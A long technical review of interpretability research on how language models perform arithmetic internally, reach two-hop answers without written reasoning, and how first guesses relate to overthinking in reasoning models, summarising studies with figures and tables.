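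To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced that number's activations with the values the formula gives for the original number. If the formula captures what the model uses, the output should shift towards the answer to the original sum. In GPT-J, substituting the real activations for the original number raised that answer's score by 8.34, and the helix values raised it by 7.21. A standard summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't just flexible enough to fit anything.

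They traced the steps most closely in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices of the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that builds the new helix. They suspect the model uses an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The helix of the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models. On some other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the standard summary, which suggests the models also represent numbers in other ways.

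### How the accounts compare with the 36 + 59 circuit

The three accounts all contain counterparts to Haiku's two pathways:

| Account | Rough size | Exact digit |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku's addition circuit | "sum is near 92" | "sum ends in 5" |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Range rules | Remainder and digit-pattern rules |
| Zhou and colleagues | Long waves | Waves with periods near 2, 5 and 10 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | The line and the circle of 100 | The circles of 2, 5 and 10 |

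This agreement across different models and methods is good evidence that the split isn't peculiar to Haiku or its transcoder, but it doesn't show that every model splits the work the same way.

The accounts differ most on what attention does. Attention contributes much of the exact information in GPT-2-XL. Nikankin and colleagues found that the important attention heads in Llama 3 8B mainly copy the numbers, while the MLPs do the calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's findings on GPT-J fall in between, with 5 of the 20 most important heads adding information about the sum directly to the output. The method used on Haiku cannot resolve this difference because it takes attention as given.

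Haiku also performs a version of the step missing from the Clock account. The position of a + b on a circle depends on products such as cos a × cos b, so a neuron cannot compute it by adding one contribution from each number. Haiku solves this problem with lookup features such as "6 plus 9". GPT-J's MLPs might do something similar, in which case the Clock would rely on a memorised table of small sums.

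### Errors close in digits but not in value

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models' wrong answers don't cluster around the right one, which they should if a rough estimate dominated the calculation. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, models are more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last.

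Comparisons gave a similar result. When Llama 3 8B had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it erred on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% that differed in the tens and 8% that differed in the hundreds. A model that relied on the numbers' size should find numbers easier to compare when they are further apart, so 121 and 171 should be easier than 121 and 122.

Levy and Geva then looked for the digits inside Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained probes to place each digit of a number on a circle with ten positions. These recovered every digit for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, while probes for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. To test whether Llama uses the digits, the researchers gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit halfway around its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The exact intended number appeared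 in only 10–15% of cases. About half the results were close to it, for instance with the intended digit changed but off by one. This is evidence that the digit representations affect the output, but much of the information must reach it in other ways.

A failed size estimate would also produce errors that are multiples of 10. Zhou and colleagues cite such errors in support of their own account, because every error GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made in their tests was a multiple of 10. An answer of 633 instead of 833 is harder to explain this way, because a poor estimate with a reliable last digit could just as easily give 643 or 793. The model must also have had reliable information about the tens, which the Clock's circle of 100 or a separate tens digit would provide.

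The errors rule out a dependable estimate that keeps every answer close to the correct value. A first guess can therefore be far from the correct answer and still match most of its digits. A researcher who counts only nearby values as signs of an early estimate would miss such a guess.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found evidence that models calculate digit by digit, as well as storing numbers that way. In Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, they identified the MLP neurons most sensitive to each digit position. They then ran 347 + 231 = 578, but replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons control only the last digit, the answer should change to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended change in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The figures for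 the 70B model were 24%, 15% and 33.5%, so separate processing of each digit was harder to demonstrate in the larger model.

These swaps avoided sums with carries. When the researchers copied units activity from a sum with a carry, usually only the last digit changed. This suggests that other components handle the carry, a step that Haiku's approximate pathway does not need.

### Looking one digit ahead

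A model that writes one digit at a time has to produce the first digit of a sum before the digits that might carry into it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models look only one digit ahead. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there is a carry whatever the units are, and the answer starts with 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units carry. They do, and the answer is 402, but a model that ignores the units has to guess between 3 and 4.

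Probes supported this idea. Just before Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B generated the first digit, probes recovered the tens digit of the answer far better than the units digit, for which accuracy stayed below 24%. Both models also had trouble with the first digit in cases where the rule doesn't determine the answer. Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits per token, made the same kind of mistake with six-digit numbers when a carry started beyond the first digit of the next token.

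The rule predicts that models will get the first digit of a two-number sum right 97.4% of the time. Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. But the predicted figure is too high for random digits, because the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. Ten of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so the rule should give about 95%. Three of the four measured accuracies are higher than that, so the models may use a little more information about the carry than the rule does.

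Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to predict. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and the researchers' predicted accuracy for the first digit falls to 88%. As the researchers added more numbers, the measured accuracy of both models declined roughly in line with the predictions, but it fell below them for sums of eight or more numbers.

A rough size estimate could produce many of the same failures. If the tens digits add up to 9, the total is close to a multiple of 100, and an estimate of "about 400" doesn't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4. Comparing 147 + 255 with 151 + 251 would help distinguish the two explanations. Both equal 402, but the tens digits in the second sum guarantee a carry, so only a model relying on a rough total should be as likely to fail on it as on the first.

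Either way, the first digit a model writes limits the answers it can give. After writing 3, it can't give 402 unless it goes back and corrects itself. A model that reasons in writing can avoid this by adding the units first.

### Newer models and other kinds of question

Recent work suggests that the Fourier account fits some models much better than others. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. They found 22 directions in its activations that largely control its answers to addition and subtraction problems. The 11 that best matched Fourier waves recovered only 23% of the full effect, while the corresponding figure in Llama 3.1 8B was 84%.

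The same study found that Gemma stores a number before using it. Just before Gemma writes the first digit, 9 of the 22 directions affect which digit it chooses, and the other 13 have little effect even though they encode the number. Juan and colleagues swapped the content of those 13 directions between answers that start with the same digit, such as 52 and 57. The first digit stayed the same, but in 77.6% of cases the second changed to match the swapped-in number. An early answer can thus have almost no effect on the next token and still determine a later one. All the answers had at most two digits, so the result doesn't contradict the one-digit lookahead. The researchers also turned off Gemma's written reasoning, so the stored answer had to last for only one more token.

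Arithmetic machinery can affect written reasoning only if it works on sums embedded in text. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models. The format considerably affected accuracy. Llama 3 8B got 75% of multiplications right as symbols, 65% as word problems and 97% as code. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved most of the performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them rapidly destroyed it.

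The researchers then took questions that the model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit. But both runs contained the same numbers, so the copied activity may have already contained the answer. The experiment shows that the later layers can use that activity in either format, but it doesn't establish why the failed run went wrong. The model could have failed earlier to identify the numbers or the operation.

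The neurons' roles also varied more across formats than the neurons themselves did. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B fell into exactly the same families of heuristic in all three formats, although the families overlapped considerably. For addition, the figure was 53.9%. All three models were base models, without the further training that produces assistants or reasoning models.

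### One algorithm or many rules?

Part of this dispute is about the level of description. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds to even results a heuristic, but such a neuron would also be expected in a model that reads the parity of a sum from a circle with a period of 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically to the two numbers being added and to their sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may similarly belong to circuits for individual digits. In a small exploratory check, they found that a neuron that responded to results from 900 to 999 was part of the hundreds circuit, and one that responded to even results was part of the units circuit. Many heuristics may therefore be parts of a more orderly procedure.

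The accounts make different predictions about unfamiliar sums. School addition works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step, but a set of learned ranges and remainders does not obviously extend to longer numbers. The evidence on such sums favours limited rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined Llama 3.2 1B after training on arithmetic. The last digits of the two numbers were easy to decode from its activations, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Even with better internal representations of numbers, accuracy collapsed on sums with more digits. Circles and helices can therefore give a model orderly arithmetic within its training range without a procedure that works beyond it.

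## Answers reached without written reasoning, by real steps or by shortcuts

Some questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", depend on a fact they don't state. Researchers call these two-hop questions because the answer to one lookup is the starting point for the next. A model that answers immediately may have taken both steps internally or used a shortcut. Either can produce the correct answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

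### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Their attribution graph contains a two-step route to this answer. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes outputting the name of a capital. The "Texas" features and this group together promote "Austin".

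The researchers tested these links by suppressing one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but barely affected the group that favours naming a capital, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the capital-naming group and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the capital-naming group itself, the model continued with something other than a capital.

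These results fit the two-step route, but they don't rule out a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which would also fail without the "Dallas" features. A better test leaves the "Dallas" features alone and replaces the Texas ones. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku output "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a direct association, it would still have output "Austin".

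But Lindsey and colleagues report that the two-step reasoning coexists with shortcut reasoning. Both favour Austin, so the output doesn't show how much each contributes. The swap doesn't show this either, because it relied on a strong artificial push. Swaps in which the replacement was not a US state needed an even stronger push.

### Unspoken steps in other questions

Earlier work had found signs of both steps, but weaker ones for the second. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", in which the unstated link is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether the indirect description made the model recall Wonder internally, and then whether stronger recall helped the model use stored information about his mother. For some types of relation, they found the two-step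 pathway in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence for the second step was only moderate and, unlike the evidence for the first, did not get stronger in larger models.

In July 2026, Anthropic tested newer models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that corrects for differences in how layers encode information. They measured how small changes to a layer's activations affect the final layer, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives a table of weights J for each layer, which they use as follows:

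score for each token = the model's final output step, applied to (J × activations)

The method also gives a direction in the activations for each token, so the researchers can swap one concept for another. If the activations contain 5 units of the "spider" direction and 1 of the "ant" direction, a swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the activations alone. When the researchers did this with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer.

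Across 50 two-hop questions, such swaps changed the answer to match the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A swap could also work because the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers swapped the answers themselves and compared where in the network each swap took effect. The concept swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests the model uses the concept before it has the answer.

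The failed swaps are harder to interpret because the model may have reached the answer directly, or the lens may have captured the concept poorly. In a related experiment, swaps failed mostly where the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens readings.

Some immediate answers involve more than one intermediate result. When Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens's top reading was 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the layers where each value affected the output.

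### Ruling out memorised answers

Most tests of two-hop reasoning look only at outputs, so they need questions that a shortcut is unlikely to answer. Asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas is a poor test because many texts mention Dallas and Austin together. Researchers can remove questions whose first and last terms often occur together in training text. But developers rarely release that text, so researchers have to search a substitute corpus. The filter also doesn't stop a model from guessing a common answer.

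Tests with invented facts control for shortcuts more strictly. Suppose a model is trained on the invented facts that Orla Venn is married to Tam Reddy and that Tam Reddy was born in Lisbon. No other text links Venn to Lisbon, so if the model can name the birthplace of Venn's spouse without written reasoning, it must have combined the two facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran tests of this kind on models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real.

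The successes are strong evidence of internal steps, because the model could not have memorised the combination. The failures are weaker evidence against them, because a model may store a fact learned in brief extra training differently from one it has met in many contexts, and so be unable to use it as an intermediate step.

### Training that produces steps or shortcuts

Arithmetic with arbitrary variables avoids the problem of memorised facts but allows other shortcuts. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b; what is c?" The model had to answer immediately. Results wrapped around after 22, as hours on a clock do after 12, which kept every number to a single token.

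When each line depended on the one just before it, the model learned to work step by step. It was trained on problems of one to five steps, and it solved 100% of new problems of those lengths, 99% of six-step problems, and nearly 90% of seven-step ones.

Lin and colleagues used activation patching to see how the model reached its answers without written reasoning. The effect of changing an early number moved to later layers as it passed from one line to the next. When they changed the early numbers but kept an intermediate result the same, the effect faded after that result, so the later steps depended on the result itself. In another test, they limited attention to the current line, and the model could no longer solve the problems at all. Letting it attend to the previous line's result quickly restored its accuracy.

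Shuffling the order of the lines during training produced a different model. It did well on problems that only added variables or subtracted numbers from them, but accuracy collapsed when a variable came after a minus sign, as in "b = 3 − a". The table gives its accuracy on problems with the lines in their natural order:

| Lines that subtract a variable | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
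| None | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| One | 83% | 33% | 20% |
| Two | 35% | 8% | 4% |

The researchers attribute this to the model stringing the numbers together without working out each variable. This works for the problem above, where 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the correct 9. If the second line is "b = 3 − a", the correct calculation becomes 4 + 3 − 6 − 2, and stringing the numbers together misses that the 6 and the 2 have changed sign. The step-by-step model's accuracy varied only slightly with such subtractions.

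Each line in the step-by-step model's task always used the previous line's result, so the model never had to work out which earlier line a variable came from. Lin and colleagues therefore describe its method, too, as dependent on a fixed pattern.

Large models available in 2024 had the same weakness. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables, so the number of steps can't explain the drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had similar trouble. These results are consistent with the shortcut, but the researchers did not examine the models' internal computations.

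*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) did look inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of its tasks, with the variables renamed, was "If x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, what is 3y − 79?" The answer is 164, and because of the multiplications, a model can't get it just by adding and subtracting the numbers as given. DeepSeek V3 got 31% of such problems right when it answered at once. At the answer position, the logit lens showed the values for the early steps in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. Here the variable comes before the minus sign, so the result doesn't show whether DeepSeek V3 would avoid GPT-4o's difficulty.

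When the researchers put meaningless dots between the question and the answer, accuracy rose to 61% and the intermediate values appeared across the dots. To test whether the model used these values, they took two problems with the same arithmetic but different values of y, and replaced the information stored at the dots in one with the information from the other. This changed the answer in 34.7% of cases but produced the other problem's answer in only 6.4%. The stored information therefore affects the output, though replacing it mostly just disrupts the calculation.

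Wrong answers can also come from real steps, as when DeepSeek V3 recalled two numbers but failed to add them. When it incorrectly answered questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, Brauer and colleagues could still find both numbers in its activations, but not their sum.

### What models can now answer at once

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, which tested models on chains of real but unrelated facts. One question was who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard, whom few texts have probably mentioned together with rubidium.

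Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual steps right, so the difficulty was in linking the facts.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic. The table combines results from both studies. It shows each model's best result on linked facts, with or without aids such as filler text or repeating the question, and its arithmetic result without filler.

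| Task, with no written reasoning | Model | Correct | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linked facts | GPT-4 | 9.7% | January 2026 |
| Two linked facts | Claude Opus 4 | 31% | January 2026 |
| Two linked facts | Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | January 2026 |
| Three linked facts | Gemini 3 Pro | 34% | January 2026 |
| Arithmetic with 5–7 operations | GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | July 2026 |
| Arithmetic with 5–7 operations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | July 2026 |
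| Arithmetic with 5–7 operations | GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | July 2026 |
| Four-digit multiplication | GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | July 2026 |
| Four-digit multiplication | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | July 2026 |
| Four-digit multiplication | GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | July 2026 |

Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on questions that linked two facts and 18% on questions that linked three. Users can't turn off this model's reasoning, so Greenblatt marked an answer wrong if the model returned any reasoning with it. Greenblatt estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that undetected reasoning had greatly inflated the scores. No model did much better than chance on questions that linked four facts.

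Baherwani and colleagues could not supply the opening of the answer for the two GPT models or Opus 4.6, so the replies they counted from these models may not be fully typical. Still, GPT-5.5's multiplication score is far higher than rough estimates could achieve. A memorised table of products is also implausible, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. The researchers did not trace how GPT-5.5 finds the answers. A long product can take several tokens to write, so the model may spread the work over more than one forward pass.

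Steps that depend on each other are much harder for models than steps they can take in parallel. In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning, and set two test questions. The easier one asks for the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one asks which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, since 76 + 6 = 82. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler text and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never got it right.

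Larger sets of similar questions showed the same gap. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it had to add the numbers from two facts, but only 7.3% when it then had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0%.

Some immediate answers are close but not exact. When Gemini 3 Pro had to recall six numerical facts and add them, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, and half the totals were 288 or more. The near misses could come from an approximate pathway like the one in Haiku, or from exact addition with one slightly wrong fact, such as a person's age at death.

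Small models are still poor at linking facts internally. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) reported tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These models recalled a person's birth year almost perfectly when the text stated it. When the text instead linked the person to someone born in the same year, most models did little better than guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter models of the standard transformer design reached about 50%. Results from small open models may therefore underestimate how much of an early answer in a leading model comes from real steps.

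### Why an early answer is not in itself a sign of bias

As models get better at answering immediately, their early answers will match their final ones more often, even if the early answers have no influence on the final ones. Suppose a model gets 10% of a set of questions right immediately and 95% right after reasoning. The two answers can agree on at most 15% of the questions, because both can be right on at most 10% and both wrong on at most 5%. If the scores are instead 98.5% and 99%, the answers must agree on at least 97.5% of the questions, because the early answer is wrong on only 1.5% and the final answer on only 1%.

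A model may also reach a correct early answer by the same steps it later writes down, such as Dallas to Texas to Austin, in which case the written reasoning describes those steps accurately. As *Physics of Language Models* points out, a model can take two internal steps for each one it writes, so a gap in the written reasoning may just be a step the model didn't need to write out.

Shortcuts are more likely than real steps to cause bias because they can give a different answer from the steps they skip. A model asked for the largest city in the state containing Dallas might favour "Dallas" by association, while first identifying the state as Texas would lead it to Houston. To detect bias in the final answer, researchers need questions like this one, or problems that models usually get wrong when they answer without written reasoning, such as those in the AIME, a difficult American mathematics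 competition.

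## First guesses and overthinking in reasoning models

Reasoning models often keep working after they reach an answer. They write "Wait", count again or try another method. *First Try Matters* (2025), a study of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, found that this reflection mostly confirms the first answer. Researchers call such redundant work overthinking.

Dang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that first guesses are one cause of overthinking. On their account, a model forms a guess from the question alone, works out an answer, and then checks that answer for longer if it disagrees with the guess. Their study combines measurements on three models with experiments on one of them.

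### A model that doubts its own count

When Dang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry", the model spelled out the word and counted three. It then wrote, "But I thought strawberry has two Rs." It counted again and got three, numbered the letters, sounded out the syllables and wrote as if it were consulting a dictionary. After several more similar doubts, it answered 3. When the researchers made it answer directly, it favoured 2.

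Here the guess appears in the text, so a reader can see what may be prolonging the work. It can also persist easily, because once "two Rs" is in the text, it is available to every later forward pass and the model needs no hidden memory of it.

Their other example is harder to interpret. A question from AIME 2024 asks for the smallest number base in which more than ten numbers have a certain property. DeepSeek-R1's direct answers ranged from 15 to 25. In its written reasoning, the model reached 211, wrote that this was "quite large", and tried several smaller bases before settling on 211. Dang and colleagues attribute the extra checking to the low guess. But the question asks for the smallest base, so a careful solver who found that 211 works would also check smaller bases.

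### Measuring the disagreement

Dang and colleagues estimate the first guess from the 64 direct answers per question described earlier, 16 from each of four templates. They discard numerical answers that differ from the most common one by orders of magnitude.

They then let the model reason normally and compare its final answer with the 64 direct ones. For numerical answers, the deviation is the mean absolute error:

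deviation = average of |direct answer − final answer|

As an invented example, suppose 48 of the 64 direct answers for "strawberry" are 2 and 16 are 3, and the model answers 3 after reasoning. The deviation is (48 × 1 + 16 × 0) / 64 = 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers use the inconsistency rate, the share of direct answers that differ from the final one. If 48 direct answers are B and the other 16 match the final answer, C, the rate is 75%.

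Deviation compares the model's first guess with its own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that guesses 2, reasons and wrongly concludes 2 has a deviation of zero.

The deviation reflects both disagreement and uncertainty, so a high value does not always mean that the model's reasoning contradicted a definite guess. If the direct answers for "strawberry" were spread evenly over 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the deviation from 3 would be 1.2, which is higher than the 0.75 in the first example, even though no wrong answer would be more common than the others.

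*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) found that models often reason even when asked for only the final answer, so asking for a direct answer would not be enough to get one. It also found that starting a model's reply for it, as these templates do, can change how some models answer. Varying the wording across the four templates reduces the influence of any one template's quirks, but does not remove an effect that all four share.

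### Longer reasoning when guess and answer disagree

Dang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model that learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. One task, CharCount, asks how often a letter occurs in a word. The researchers chose 10,000 words that contain the letter at least three times and have at least one pair of identical letters side by side, because a model may receive such a pair as a single token and miscount. They wrote the questions in Chinese and English. The other tasks were KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles with four options, several of which may be right, and the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025.

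For each model and task, the questions were split into a low-deviation half and a high-deviation half. The table gives the average reasoning length in tokens.

| Task | Model | Correct directly | Correct after reasoning | Length, low deviation | Length, high deviation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharCount (Chinese) | DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% | 557 | 736 | 32% |
| CharCount (Chinese) | QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 92.6% | 716 | 866 | 21% |
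| CharCount (Chinese) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% | 73.3% | 944 | 1,229 | 30% |
| KnowLogic | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4% | 54.0% | 2,966 | 4,214 | 42% |
| KnowLogic | QwQ-32B | 29.7% | 51.6% | 5,695 | 7,167 | 26% |
| KnowLogic | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24.9% | 27.2% | 5,714 | 6,928 | 21% |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 7,935 | 9,764 | 23% |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B | 0.0% | 73.3% | 10,240 | 13,522 | 32% |
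| AIME 2024 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.0% | 63.3% | 8,882 | 12,710 | 43% |

The high-deviation half was longer every time, by 21% to 43%. The increase was 26% to 38% on AIME 2025 and 15% to 21% on the English version of CharCount. Words that signal reflection, such as "wait" and "but", also became more common as deviation rose.

DeepSeek-R1's most common direct answer was right on only one of the 30 AIME questions from 2024, compared with 23 after reasoning.

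In extreme cases, a model repeats the same text until it runs out of space. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did this on 6.6% of high-deviation CharCount questions and 2.8% of low-deviation ones. The researchers then had to use the last number in the unfinished text as the final answer.

### Could harder questions explain the pattern?

A hard question can make a model both guess badly and reason for longer, without the guess affecting the reasoning. Dang and colleagues address this by measuring how long each model takes to reach its first answer. They argue that if high-deviation questions were harder, models should also take longer to reach that answer. In most cases the length was about the same in every group, and the extra tokens came after the first answer.

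This control is useful but imperfect. The researchers find the first answer by searching for the earliest passage that contains the final answer. In a counting task, that passage may contain the digit 3 only as the position of a letter, before the model has finished counting. On multiple-choice questions, the model may not name its option, so the researchers sometimes rely on words that suggest it has reached a conclusion. On KnowLogic, DeepSeek-R1's first solutions were shorter in the group with the lowest deviation, which Dang and colleagues acknowledge may mean those questions were easier.

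The length of a first solution also doesn't measure how likely it is to be wrong. Two ten-letter words take about equally long to spell out, but the model may be less certain of one spelling, which would be a good reason to check that word again. This uncertainty could increase both the deviation and the amount of checking.

There is some evidence of such a link in models not trained to reason at length. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measured how concentrated a model's probabilities were before it reasoned. On common-sense questions, Mistral-7B tended to write less when it strongly favoured one option. To separate the effects of uncertainty and disagreement, researchers could compare two groups of questions with the same deviation, one where the direct answers agree on a single wrong value and one where they are scattered. If disagreement is what leads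 to checking, models should check more on the first group.

The size of the answer is another possible explanation for the AIME results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed about 50 for every question would have a deviation of 20 when the answer was 70, and 850 when it was 900. The high-deviation half would then mostly contain questions with large answers, and the guesses would reflect only a general tendency towards small numbers. A simple check would be to recalculate each question's deviation using the direct answers to other questions. If the recalculated deviations predicted length equally well, the model's guess about the particular problem would add nothing to the prediction.

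AIME also has only 15 questions in each half, too few for a precise comparison. DeepSeek-R1's average lengths on the 2024 questions differed by about 1,800 tokens between the halves, but lengths within each half had a standard deviation of about 6,000, so two random groups of 15 would often differ by as much. All three models showed the same trend in both years, which is some evidence that it is real, but they answered the same questions, so their results are not independent. The letter-counting result is much more reliable because each half has thousands of words, which makes a gap of 179 tokens far too large to be chance.

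### Removing the question after the first answer

Dang and colleagues tested for a causal effect by letting R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reason until it first gave its answer, then deleting the question from the prompt and letting it continue. If the question keeps bringing the model back to its first guess, the model should check less once the question is gone.

They measured the reduction only over the part of the reasoning that came after the first answer:

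reduction = (original length − length with question removed) / (original length − position of first answer)

On AIME 2024, the original reasoning averaged 10,796 tokens, and the first answer came after 5,023. Removing the question cut the total to 7,706. This reduction of 3,090 tokens is 29% of the original length and 53.5% of the 5,773 tokens that originally followed the first answer.

| Task | Correct with question | Correct with question removed | Reduction after first answer |
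|---|---|---|---|
| CharCount (English) | 93.8% | 93.2% | 31.1% |
| CharCount (Chinese) | 73.4% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| KnowLogic | 27.2% | 29.3% | 33.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 34.3% |

Accuracy barely changed on most tasks, so much of the deleted reasoning was redundant. The model solved one more question on AIME 2024 and three more on AIME 2025. Dang and colleagues attribute these gains largely to cases where the model had previously been stuck repeating itself.

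The experiment shows that access to the question prolongs the reasoning, but not that a guess is responsible, because deleting the question also removes what the model needs to check its work. A model trained to reread the question, for example to confirm whether the answer should be a radius or a diameter, may finish sooner when it can't do so, even if it never guessed.

Another comparison gives slightly more support to the guess as the explanation. If the question matters because it revives a conflicting guess, removing it should have a larger effect on high-deviation words. On the Chinese CharCount questions, removing the question cut the average length from 1,229 to 838 tokens in the high-deviation half and from 935 to 727 in the low-deviation half. If both halves reached their first answer at the overall average of 245 tokens, the reasoning after that answer fell by about 40% and 30%,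 respectively. But removing the question would also prevent more checking if the model were less sure of its count for high-deviation words.

Deleting the original question may also leave the guess in place. DeepSeek-R1 restated the strawberry question in its reasoning and wrote that it remembered two Rs. A model that has done this can still read both after the original question is deleted. A cleaner experiment would keep the question and remove only the information about the guess.

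### Training in a wrong or right belief

Dang and colleagues come closer to that by changing the model's belief instead of the prompt. They took the 500 Chinese CharCount words with the lowest deviation and the 500 with the highest, excluding words that had made the model repeat itself endlessly. For each word, they wrote 50 versions of a statement such as "There are 3 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'" and fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on them. They then asked it to count the letters in that word.

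The researchers paired low-deviation words with false statements and high-deviation words with true ones. Because any fine-tuning might change the length of the reasoning, they compared the results with those from training on similar statements about other words.

| Words tested | Training statements | Average length in tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low deviation | False, about other words | 355.5 | 89.5% |
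| Low deviation | False, about the tested word | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| High deviation | True, about other words | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| High deviation | True, about the tested word | 412.1 | 76.6% |

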